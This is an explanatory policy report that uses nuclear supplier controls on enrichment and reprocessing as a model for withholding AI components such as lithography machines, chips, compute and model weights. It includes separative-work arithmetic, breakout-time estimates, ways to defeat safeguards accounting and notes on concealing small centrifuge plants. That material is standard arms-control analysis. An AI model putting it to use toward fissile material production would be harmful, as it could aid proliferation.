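# Which advanced AI components could be withheld as enrichment and reprocessing technology is

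## What nuclear suppliers withhold, and the AI components that might be treated alike

Countries that build nuclear power stations sell reactors and reactor fuel to much of the world, but they seldom sell plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Such plants have civilian uses, but they can also produce the material for a bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting states that first met after India's 1974 nuclear test, has published common guidelines on this trade since 1978. Under these guidelines, suppliers withhold the sensitive plants, which means that they refuse to transfer them, or transfer them only on strict conditions, while still selling related goods and services.

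Advanced AI also depends on specialised equipment and skills, and a few companies in a few countries control parts of that supply chain. Whether those countries could withhold one of these parts, as nuclear suppliers withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, depends largely on how few suppliers there are, how long an excluded state would need to catch up, whether inspectors can see and count the part, and whether anyone can tell its benign use from its dangerous one.

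### What enrichment and reprocessing do

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share to about 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Most plants today use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect thousands of them in cascades, each feeding slightly richer gas to the next. An operator who rearranges the pipes, or feeds the product through again, can enrich uranium to weapon grade with the same machines.

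The distance from 4% to 90% is much shorter than it looks. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4%, the plant has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 7 in 175. Removing another 140 gives 20%, and 27 more gives 90%. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. By that measure, for a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, fuel at 4% already embodies about two thirds of the work needed for weapon-grade uranium, and material at 20% about nine tenths. A plant just big enough to refuel one large reactor, at some 20 tonnes of fuel a year, could instead make enough for roughly twenty bombs a year. (This counts 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, the planning figure of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites.)

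Reprocessing starts with spent reactor fuel. While a reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which makes up about 1% of the spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor. The rest of the fuel gives the plutonium some protection, because spent fuel is so radioactive that people can work with it only behind heavy shielding. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and chemically separates the uranium and plutonium. According to *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012), a fuel factory can then blend the plutonium with uranium to make mixed oxide fuel, or a weapons programme can put it in a bomb. A tonne of spent fuel contains slightly more than the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA reckons is needed for one bomb. Plutonium from power reactors is less convenient for weapons than plutonium made for the purpose, but it is usable.

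A state that buys reactors and low-enriched fuel but has no enrichment or reprocessing plant therefore still lacks bomb material. Once it has either plant, it mostly just has to decide to make some. The law then offers limited protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, allows members to withdraw, so a state could in theory import a plant lawfully, leave the treaty and switch to weapons. Viski cites North Korea, which withdrew in 2003, but the example is imperfect because the Soviet Union had supplied it with a research reactor, not an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

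### Paragraphs 6 and 7: the conditions of supply

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) cover nuclear exports generally, including reactors, and two paragraphs deal specifically with sensitive technology. The guidelines have no legal force of their own. Each of the 48 participating governments applies them through its national law and makes its own licensing decisions, according to the group's account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

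Paragraph 6 begins with a general "policy of restraint" towards anything sensitive that is usable for nuclear weapons. Restraint applies especially where more than one member has recently refused dual-use exports (goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses) to organisations in the buyer's country. For enrichment and reprocessing the paragraph then becomes specific. Suppliers should not authorise a transfer unless the recipient meets at least these six criteria:

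1. It belongs to the NPT and complies fully with it.
2. It has no serious breach of its IAEA inspection agreement under consideration by the agency's board, and no outstanding board demands to put its conduct right. The IAEA must also be able to carry out inspections there. The board or the UN Security Council can lift this bar by deciding that adequate assurances exist.
3. It follows the NSG guidelines itself and has reported to the Security Council that it runs effective export controls.
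4. It has signed an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, keeps safeguards (inspection and accounting of nuclear material) in place for ever, and covers any transfer to a third country.
5. It has promised the supplier to guard the plant and material to an agreed standard.
6. It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and accepts the international safety conventions.

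The words "at least" make the six criteria a minimum. A state that meets all six is still not entitled to a plant, because suppliers may also take into account any relevant factors "at their national discretion".

A separate clause says the recipient should have brought into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information, access at short notice and the right to take environmental samples outside declared sites. The protocol exists because, before 1991, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who checked only what it declared. "Pending this", a supplier may accept suitable safeguards that include a regional accounting arrangement. That phrase accommodates Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other through a joint agency and had not signed the protocol. Brazil reads it as a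 permanent alternative, though "pending" suggests a temporary one. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, thought the ambiguity would rarely be tested, since no holder of the technology was likely to supply either country.

Before a transfer begins, the supplier should consult the other members about its terms. Suppliers should also encourage the buyer to accept a plant with supplier or multinational participation instead of a purely national one. The idea is that foreign partners would notice if the plant's purpose changed, and that a government would find a jointly owned plant harder to take over. However, a buyer can insist on a national plant without breaking any rule.

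Paragraph 7 adds terms for enrichment alone. Suppliers should seek a legally binding promise that the recipient will not use the plant, or any plant based on the same technology, to enrich uranium above 20%. They should also try, as far as practicable, to design the plant so that it cannot exceed that level. The cap predates 2011, but the older wording let the recipient exceed it with the supplier's consent and notice to the IAEA. Given the arithmetic above, stopping at 20% leaves only a small margin before weapons-grade uranium. The promise is useful mainly because enriching above 20% would be a clear breach that inspectors can detect.

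For enrichment methods already proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology". They should also seek terms that do not permit or enable the recipient to replicate the plant. Under this arrangement, called black-box transfer, the recipient gets working centrifuges and can run them but does not learn how to make more. Suppliers still share information to the extent that regulators need it or operators need it for safety.

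The United States had wanted a stricter version, under which exporters would supply only complete plants and, if the recipient agreed, help operate them. According to Viski, Canada was among those opposed. The compromise lets partners share the technology of a new enrichment method while they are developing it, but the black-box terms must apply before they deploy a prototype. Members of a joint enrichment enterprise may also share enabling technology among themselves. The rules therefore keep the technology among existing holders and their partners, though a state may gain access by becoming a partner.

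### The 2011 compromise, and the text now in force

These conditions replaced a proposed ban. Before 2011 the guidelines called for little more than restraint. In 2004, after investigators uncovered the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which had spread enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, President George W. Bush urged the group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing plants to every state that did not already have full-scale, working ones. Virtually all the other members objected, Hibbs writes. The NPT supported their position, since Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy without discrimination and makes no exception for any type of technology. France proposed criteria instead of a ban, Canada drafted a set, and in 2008 the United States accepted this approach. Members took three more years to agree on the criteria. Turkey would not accept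 a test of regional stability, because suppliers might refuse it on account of its neighbours. South Africa objected to requiring an Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, and was the last to consent, in June 2011. The final text dropped the stability test and moved the protocol into a separate, looser clause. Hibbs judged that dropping the test changed nothing in substance, because suppliers can use their national discretion to apply it without naming it.

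The Nuclear Suppliers Group posts agreed changes to its guidelines on its website each year as a preliminary update, and every three years it sends a consolidated text to the IAEA for official publication. Governments choose which of the two to act on, according to the group's *Guidelines* page. The newest text of the nuclear transfer guidelines on the group's site is the July 2023 update. The latest official version on the IAEA's list, as of July 2025, was Revision 14, from October 2019. A July 2025 update concerns only the separate list of dual-use goods, according to the group's home page in June 2026. The choice of version does not matter here, because the relevant paragraphs have the same substance in the July 2023 text as in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013).

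### Paragraph 12: selling the service instead

The nuclear suppliers' policy differs from a plain embargo because they limit access to a component but help buyers get the service it provides. In paragraph 12 of the guidelines, they agree to facilitate access to nuclear material for peaceful uses and to encourage buyers to make the fullest use of the commercial market and other international mechanisms for fuel services. A country that wants electricity does not need an enrichment plant if it can buy enriched fuel.

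India is the clearest case. It never joined the NPT, and for years NSG members could sell it very little. In September 2008 the group made an exception that opened trade in reactors and fuel for India's civilian sites, but left sensitive exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of its guidelines. US officials had already told the Senate in 2005, as Hibbs quotes, "We do not intend to provide enrichment or reprocessing technology to India." In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates explicitly gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for nuclear cooperation. Other buyers were less willing, and Viski notes that later US deals dropped the clause.

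The offer of fuel in paragraph 12 includes no guaranteed quantity or price, and no supplier of last resort. Iran has long argued that it had to develop enrichment because the NSG systematically denied it both technology and fuel, and Hibbs reports that the argument resonates with many developing states. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes the balance between preventing proliferation and promoting peaceful use as a long-standing point of contention under the NPT. Suppliers also disagree about this balance. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, a delegate of Russia, which is a member of the NSG, insisted that the treaty does not restrict the fuel cycle or the level of enrichment (Kondratenkov, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

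The suppliers' guidelines set criteria for which states might be eligible to receive enrichment or reprocessing technology, but in practice the suppliers have been stricter and have nearly always refused. Hibbs reports that since 1978 members have willingly transferred the technology in very few cases, mostly to states that already had it. Viski found no state that had acquired the capability by openly importing it from a supplier since the group was formed. States that wanted it used smugglers, false paperwork, dual-use goods and recruited scientists.

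### The AI supply chain, from machine to answer

An AI model reaches its users at the end of a chain that begins with a machine for printing patterns.

**Lithography machine.** Computer chips are slices of silicon with billions of tiny switches, built up in layers. A lithography machine projects the pattern of each layer onto the silicon with light. This lets a chip factory draw very small features accurately and in volume. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. An older method, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, can also make advanced chips, but it has to print the finest layers several times.

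**Chip factory.** The factory combines lithography with hundreds of other steps, such as etching, depositing thin films and measuring the result, and a batch of silicon takes months to process. Chip designers often own no factory. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make most of its chips. The working processors are then packaged with fast memory from other specialised firms and leave as finished goods.

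An **AI chip** is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, which make up most of the computation in training and running a large model. It is a physical object that customs officers can inspect. The buyer can use it for any model and for much scientific computing.

**Data centre.** One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so a data centre connects many thousands of them with fast networks and supplies the electricity and cooling. The computing power it provides, called compute, can be measured in operations or in the number of chips multiplied by time. The owner can use the compute or rent it to customers, who can use it from another country without physical access to the chips.

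A **training run** combines compute, data and skill. The model begins as a very large set of random numbers. A program shows it a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts every number slightly to reduce that error, repeating this over trillions of fragments of text. In later stages, the model practises tasks, and the program reinforces the attempts that score well. As a rule of thumb, the first stage takes six operations per number in the model for every fragment of text. A model of 100 billion numbers trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish in just under a month. Leading models need much more compute, as well as training know-how, meaning the methods, data recipes, code and experience that keep a run from wasting compute.

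**Weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. The 100 billion weights in the example, at two bytes each, would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models). Others keep them on servers they own or rent (closed-weight models).

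**Hosted access.** With a closed-weight model, the user sends a question or task over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and return only the output. The developer can record what the user asks, refuse some requests and close the account.

At most points along this chain a supplier could copy the nuclear arrangement, by keeping back a component and selling something made with it.

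| Component withheld | What the supplier could still sell |
|---|---|
| Enrichment plant (the nuclear model) | Reactor fuel |
| Lithography machine | Finished AI chips |
| AI chips | Computing time in data centres the supplier controls |
| Rented computing for training | Hosted access to finished models |
| Model weights | Hosted access to the same model |
| Hosted access to a leading model | Hosted access to a weaker one |
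| Training know-how | A finished model, hosted or as weights |

The black-box approach suits AI chips better than model weights. A chip is already close to being a black box, since a buyer can run it for years without learning how to manufacture one. But a recipient of model weights can copy them perfectly, as often as it likes, without knowing how the developer trained the model, so no contract term can protect weights as well as sealing protects centrifuge technology. Even when the developer keeps the weights and provides only hosted access, a customer can recover part of the model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Using reactor fuel, by contrast, does not teach a buyer how to build the centrifuge that enriched it.

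## Four features that made enrichment and reprocessing possible to withhold

Refusing to sell a component works best under four conditions: few suppliers have it, buyers would need a long time to make it themselves, inspectors can physically check for it, and its benign uses are clearly distinct from its dangerous ones. Enrichment and reprocessing meet these conditions imperfectly, so it matters how far they fall short on each.

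### Few holders

A component passes this test if the governments that can license its export are few enough to agree to withhold it, and no government outside the agreement is able and willing to supply it. Exporters need a government licence, so three rival firms in one country count as one holder.

Commercial enrichment has few suppliers. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, four companies had 99.8% of the world's capacity in 2022: Russia's Rosatom (44%), the British-Dutch-German company Urenco (29%), China's CNNC (14%) and France's Orano (12%). Brazil and Japan also had small plants. The only commercial capacity in the United States is Urenco's plant in New Mexico, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (McGoldrick, 2011) notes that Urenco supplied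 the plant's centrifuges as a black box. The United States is therefore not allowed to see their design, even though it was the first country to make a bomb from enriched uranium.

The enrichment industry is expanding, but only in countries that already enrich uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists new or larger plants in France, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and the United States, as well as several new American companies.

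Commercial reprocessing has even fewer sellers. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2023*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, lists two French plants at La Hague that can each handle 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and a Russian plant that can handle 400. Britain had shut its plant at Sellafield, and Japan had not yet started its 800-tonne plant at Rokkasho.

With so few sellers, one or two governments can cut off much of the legal supply. McGoldrick recounts that in the mid-1970s exporters were negotiating to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil. Under American pressure, France announced in December 1976 that it would authorise no more bilateral sales of reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. South Korea and Taiwan never built full-scale plants. But when so few countries hold the technology, any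 one of them can also undo a policy of withholding it. In 1995 Russia's atomic energy minister secretly agreed to supply Iran with a centrifuge plant, and Russia dropped the idea only after the United States found out and objected.

The nuclear case meets this condition for commercial supply but only partly for the capacity to make weapons. One bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 5,400 separative work units (SWU), as calculated later in this section. Friess and colleagues list enrichment plants, some of them idle, in fourteen states. Four of those states, India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, are outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their known capacity was commercially negligible, at less than 0.2% of the world total in 2023, before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants in June 2025. However, the one North Korean plant on the list, at 8,000 SWU a year, could make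 more than a bomb's worth annually, and Pakistan's technology has already reached three other countries.

### Lead time

Lead time is how long a determined state, cut off from supply, would need to make the component on its own. A component passes this test if its lead time is longer than suppliers need to notice the attempt and respond, which in practice means a lead time of several years. It fails if the state can make a usable version within months or manage with a substitute.

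When a technology keeps improving, it takes much longer to develop a version that can compete commercially than the crudest version that can do harm. Urenco's founding partners began with centrifuges that produced 1 SWU a year or less and by 2004 had machines approaching 100 SWU a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Even with that experience, Urenco does not expect the plant it began building in New Mexico in August 2026 to produce anything before 2032. A bomb programme does not need these improvements, because five or six thousand of the early machines would make enough material for one weapon a year.

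American officials tried to estimate the shorter of the two. The National Security Archive (2012) published declassified studies by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1960 the company estimated that a highly industrial country, such as West Germany or Sweden, could produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges in about five years. A country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country. In 1964 the company raised its estimate for an industrial country to eight years, or five if the country had some technical knowledge of American work. An intermediate country, such as Israel or Brazil, would need nine years, or seven with that knowledge. On these estimates, keeping the American work secret would delay a country by two or three years.

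Suppliers keep secret both documents and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not convey. A modern centrifuge rotor turns 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute, and a small imbalance can wreck it. Even with a drawing that gives the dimensions, material and tolerances, a technician needs experience to balance the rotor, bring it safely through the speeds at which it vibrates, and keep thousands of machines running together when some are failing. In 1960, Union Carbide knew of nobody who had successfully run even two centrifuges connected to each other.

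Because people carry tacit knowledge, a state can acquire it by hiring them. The wartime American project abandoned centrifuges because they kept breaking down. Soviet engineers later solved the problem with help from captured specialists, including the Austrian Gernot Zippe. After Zippe's release, the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in 1957 to describe the work and recruited him in 1958 to reproduce it at the University of Virginia. Union Carbide then assigned no more than 15 people to work on a machine of the Soviet type. Within 15 months they could make every part themselves and had run a working cascade. The company's own estimates for other countries were all far higher, but an American contractor with access to Zippe's results was not a typical newcomer.

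### The Khan network

Pakistan shortened its lead time by theft. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, then a metallurgist in the Dutch part of Urenco's programme, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, write that Pakistan's industry was still too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help, so Khan built a purchasing network of foreign businessmen, engineers and suppliers, mostly in Europe. Pakistan had weapon-grade uranium by about the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after the theft.

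Khan then turned the purchasing network into an export business. Iran became its first major customer in 1987, receiving centrifuge designs and sample machines. In 1994 and 1995 the network sent Iran two containers of P1 centrifuges, an early type that Pakistan was replacing, and soon afterwards it sent drawings of the better P2. Iran told inspectors that it met the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999. In 1990 Khan's intermediary offered Iraq bomb designs and help with enrichment, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap, and war began three months later. North Korea received centrifuge parts and know-how, though Albright and Hinderstein had few details of that trade.

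Libya placed the largest order. It bought 20 assembled P1 machines in 1997 and parts for another 200, and then ordered 10,000 P2s, enough to make material for more than ten bombs a year. A P2 has about 100 different components, so the network had to get about a million parts made, which it did in workshops outside Pakistan. The network also offered training, a bomb design, and a factory where Libya could make more centrifuges. Much of the factory's equipment came from or through Spain and Italy, by way of Dubai. Some of it was adequate for making centrifuges but was not on any control list.

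Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s without stopping this trade. In October 2003, American and British intelligence services had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where authorities found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Pakistan detained Khan early in 2004.

Withholding still delayed the network's customers, in Iran's case by many years. Iran had drawings and sample machines in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a full cascade, of 164 machines, until April 2006. Supplier restraint does not account for all of those 19 years, since Iran was at war until 1988, worked in secret for most of the period, and suspended enrichment for about two years under diplomatic pressure. Libya had money, drawings, thousands of parts and a supplier who offered to solve its problems. After six years it still could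 not assemble a complete P2 from the parts of its big order, because the network had not delivered the rotor tubes, which require a very strong steel that few firms produce. But withholding did not prevent Pakistan or Iran from enriching uranium, and Brazil, Argentina and South Africa built plants after suppliers had turned them down.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that even the delay can last. After studying centrifuge development in twenty countries, Kemp concluded that nearly every state can now build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign assistance or materials that exporters could control. Kemp counted 14 countries that had obtained centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources (reported in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp, a former State Department adviser, said the technical barrier faded in the 1970s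 and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges. He said that running a research programme is still hard, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions.

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, by contrast, holds that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea couldn't make centrifuges themselves and relied on buying abroad. The two positions can be reconciled, because Kemp's list of countries includes Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and built no bomb, while the states that most worried suppliers had weaker industries. A refusal delayed those states by years, because it forced disorganised programmes to do the part they were worst at. But Kemp is surely right about the trend. The machine has stayed the same while the states have become more capable, so enrichment still passes the lead-time test for some states, but for fewer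 each decade.

Reprocessing technology is less secret than enrichment technology. McGoldrick points out that the United States declassified reprocessing long ago but still classifies centrifuges. Reprocessing is difficult because operators must work on spent fuel by remote control, and a state also needs a reactor to supply that fuel.

### Physical inspectability

To pass this test, a component must be identifiable and countable, so that inspectors can notice a missing quantity in time for other states to act. Inspectors must also have a fair chance of finding an undeclared component. A component fails if its owner can copy or move it without leaving a physical trace.

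At declared nuclear plants, inspectors rely on material accounting. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks inside pipes. Inspectors therefore also take their own measurements, seal containers, leave cameras running, and compare the operator's records with those of whoever sent or received the material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to defeat these checks, such as falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection.

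Inspectors should be able to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The earlier bomb counts used the significant quantities for plutonium (8 kg) and for uranium enriched to 20% or more (25 kg of contained uranium-235). For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment, the significant quantity is 75 kg of contained uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing and, according to the glossary, should not be confused with critical masses, the amounts that sustain a chain reaction.

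A significant quantity is more than the minimum needed for a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The IAEA's threshold is partly a budget decision, because adopting the lower number would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and Moore thinks it is already chronically short of money.

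Inspectors also have to work fast enough. The glossary estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn its material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

| Starting material | Time to finished weapon parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds, or fresh mixed oxide fuel | 1–3 weeks |
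| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 3–12 months |

This system works less well at a large reprocessing plant. The 800 tonnes of spent fuel that Rokkasho would process each year would contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities. A measurement error of just 1% would come to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone whether that plutonium was still in the pipes or had been removed from the plant. Extra cameras, seals and permanent inspectors reduce the problem but add to the cost. McGoldrick describes such plants as challenging and costly to inspect, with no certainty of detecting a diversion in time.

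Inspectors use environmental sampling to check the declarations themselves. They wipe surfaces in and around a building with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and measure their isotopes. Dust from a plant that enriches uranium only to 4% should contain no uranium enriched to 90%. In Iran in 2003, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, and the traces suggested that some equipment had arrived from abroad already contaminated. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult, but inspectors have to know which building to sample.

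Enrichment plants used to be easy to find because the older method, gaseous diffusion, required enormous buildings that gave off a lot of heat. This method pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, and each pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.4%, so making weapon-grade material takes thousands of passes, with a compressor for each. A centrifuge raises the ratio by 20% to 50%, so a centrifuge plant needs only 30 to 40 stages. The World Nuclear Association estimates that diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit (SWU), and modern centrifuges about 50.

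At that second rate, a plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would draw about 30 kilowatts on average. Older machines would need more, but *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. It would give off about as much heat per square metre as a restaurant kitchen, so infrared cameras would not pick it out. Most of its pipes operate below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in, and what little gas escapes is undetectable more than a few kilometres away.

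Declared enrichment plants are therefore inspectable, but hidden centrifuge plants are not. A large reprocessing plant is easy to find, but the plutonium passing through it is hard to measure. The plutonium route is harder to conceal than the centrifuge route because it also needs a reactor.

### A clear line between benign and dangerous use

A component passes the last test if an outsider can tell benign use from dangerous use, either from the component itself or from how its owner runs it, and if switching from benign to dangerous use takes long enough for others to react. It fails if the same equipment doing the same work serves both purposes and only the owner's intention differs.

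For enrichment, the arithmetic settles most of the matter. Engineers calculate separative work as

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V gives a value to each concentration:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction.

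A plant whose waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 needs about 218 kg of natural uranium (0.711%) to make 1 kg at 90%, and it discards about 217 kg. The three terms are then 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

Now suppose that the operator stops at 5%, the top of the usual range for reactor fuel, and continues later. Each kilogram at 5% costs 7.2 SWU. The second step needs 20.8 kg of it, so the operator has already spent about 150 of the 193 SWU while making what looks like ordinary fuel. The second step yields 1 kg at 90% and 19.8 kg back at the natural concentration, which can go in again as feed, and costs only 43 SWU. (If the second step also strips its waste down to 0.3%, it needs less fuel and more work, and the split is 137 and 56.) The same calculation for other stopping points gives:

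| Stopping point | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU already spent | SWU still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.8 kg | 150 | 43 |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 | 16 |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 189 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 | 0 |

These figures mark no boundary, and they show how little time a state that has stopped partway would need to finish. One significant quantity of uranium-235 is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes about 5,400 SWU to make from natural uranium. A plant that could do this in a year would need less than three months if it started with 5% fuel, and about eight days if it started with 60% material, ignoring losses and the time to rearrange the pipes. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021. By February 2023, according to Friess and colleagues, it had 87.5 kg of this material, about enough for two bombs once enriched to 90%.

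There is no physical line, so governments had to draw one. Part of it is the 20% enrichment cap in the suppliers' guidelines. Inspectors can check this cap, and 20% is also the level at which the IAEA starts to treat uranium as directly usable in weapons. Commercial demand is now moving towards the cap because some new reactor designs need fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that Urenco plans to make up to 27 tonnes of such fuel a year in Britain from 2031. The American company Centrus says a planned cascade of 120 large centrifuges will make 6 tonnes a year.

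Shared ownership can also separate the product from the technology. At Eurodif, a French plant with Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian shareholders, the foreign partners had a claim on the product but no access to the technology. Russia runs a centre at Angarsk in Siberia on similar terms, with Kazakh, Armenian and Ukrainian shareholders. A partner in such a plant can buy fuel but has no centrifuges at home to turn to weapons use. However, the host can also withhold the fuel. Iran faced limits even on its share of Eurodif's product, which did not encourage other states to depend on this arrangement.

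Reprocessing has no equivalent of the 20% cap. A reprocessing plant's normal product is separated plutonium, which the IAEA estimates could be made into weapon parts in one to three weeks, and blending it into mixed oxide fuel leaves it in the same category. The only difference between civilian and military use is where the plutonium goes next. Reprocessing therefore fails this test, which enrichment passes with the help of rules and inspectors.

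### The standard to apply to AI components

Suppliers have withheld enrichment and reprocessing technology for half a century, even though it falls well short of fully having all four features. Few hold it at commercial scale, but more hold it at the scale needed for a bomb. States with weak research programmes still need considerable time to develop it, though that time is shrinking. Inspectors can count declared material but may never find a small centrifuge plant, and governments chose where to draw the line between fuel and weapons. An AI component should not have to do better than this to be worth withholding. A chip that is sometimes smuggled through customs, or a somewhat arbitrary regulatory threshold, is no worse than the flaws nuclear suppliers have tolerated.

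The nuclear standard is still hard for AI controls to meet, because delaying a rival may achieve less in AI. The nuclear delay was useful because it gave inspectors, diplomats and intelligence services years to act, and because a centrifuge design from the 1960s is still about as dangerous as it ever was. In AI, both the leading models and the cost of matching an older one change within months. A two-year delay could therefore keep a rival well behind the leaders without preventing it from gaining all the capabilities that first worried the supplier.

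## Lithography machines for making advanced chips

Lithography machines are probably the AI components most like enrichment plants, because they are rare and very hard to copy. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019, but ASML sold China hundreds of the older immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese factories now make AI chips with these older machines, and the US Congress is considering whether to ban further sales and cut off repairs.

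### How an EUV machine prints a wafer

A chip factory coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical and projects a pattern of light onto it. A chemical developer then washes away part of the coating, and the factory etches or fills the silicon left bare. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, each of which must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Immersion DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres.

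No lamp produces enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so the machine makes it from molten tin:

1. A nozzle shoots tin droplets, each thinner than a hair, into a vacuum chamber at a rate of about 50,000 a second.
2. A weak laser pulse hits each droplet in flight and flattens it into a disc.
3. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light.
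4. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine, while flowing hydrogen keeps tin from building up on the mirror.
5. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which is itself a mirror and carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size.
6. A last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto the wafer. Mask and wafer sweep past the light together, and the machine then moves on to the next chip.

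Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and the light travels through a vacuum. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so about 2% is left after ten mirrors and the mask (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). The power of the light source therefore largely determines how many wafers the machine can print an hour. A current ASML machine prints 160 or more.

ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys most of its parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the carbon dioxide laser. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, developed the light source. These parts must work together almost without error. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) points out that small deviations in temperature, vibration, alignment or cleanliness reduce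 the share of chips that work and can ruin the whole process.

### One seller, and a Dutch licence

ASML has recently sold between 40 and 55 EUV machines a year, and the standard model costs roughly $200 million. Its customers are a handful of chipmakers, chiefly TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SK Hynix. EUV passes the few-holders test more clearly than enrichment does, because only the Dutch government can license the export of a finished machine. Germany and the United States could stop production by withholding the mirrors or the light source, but neither could supply a complete machine.

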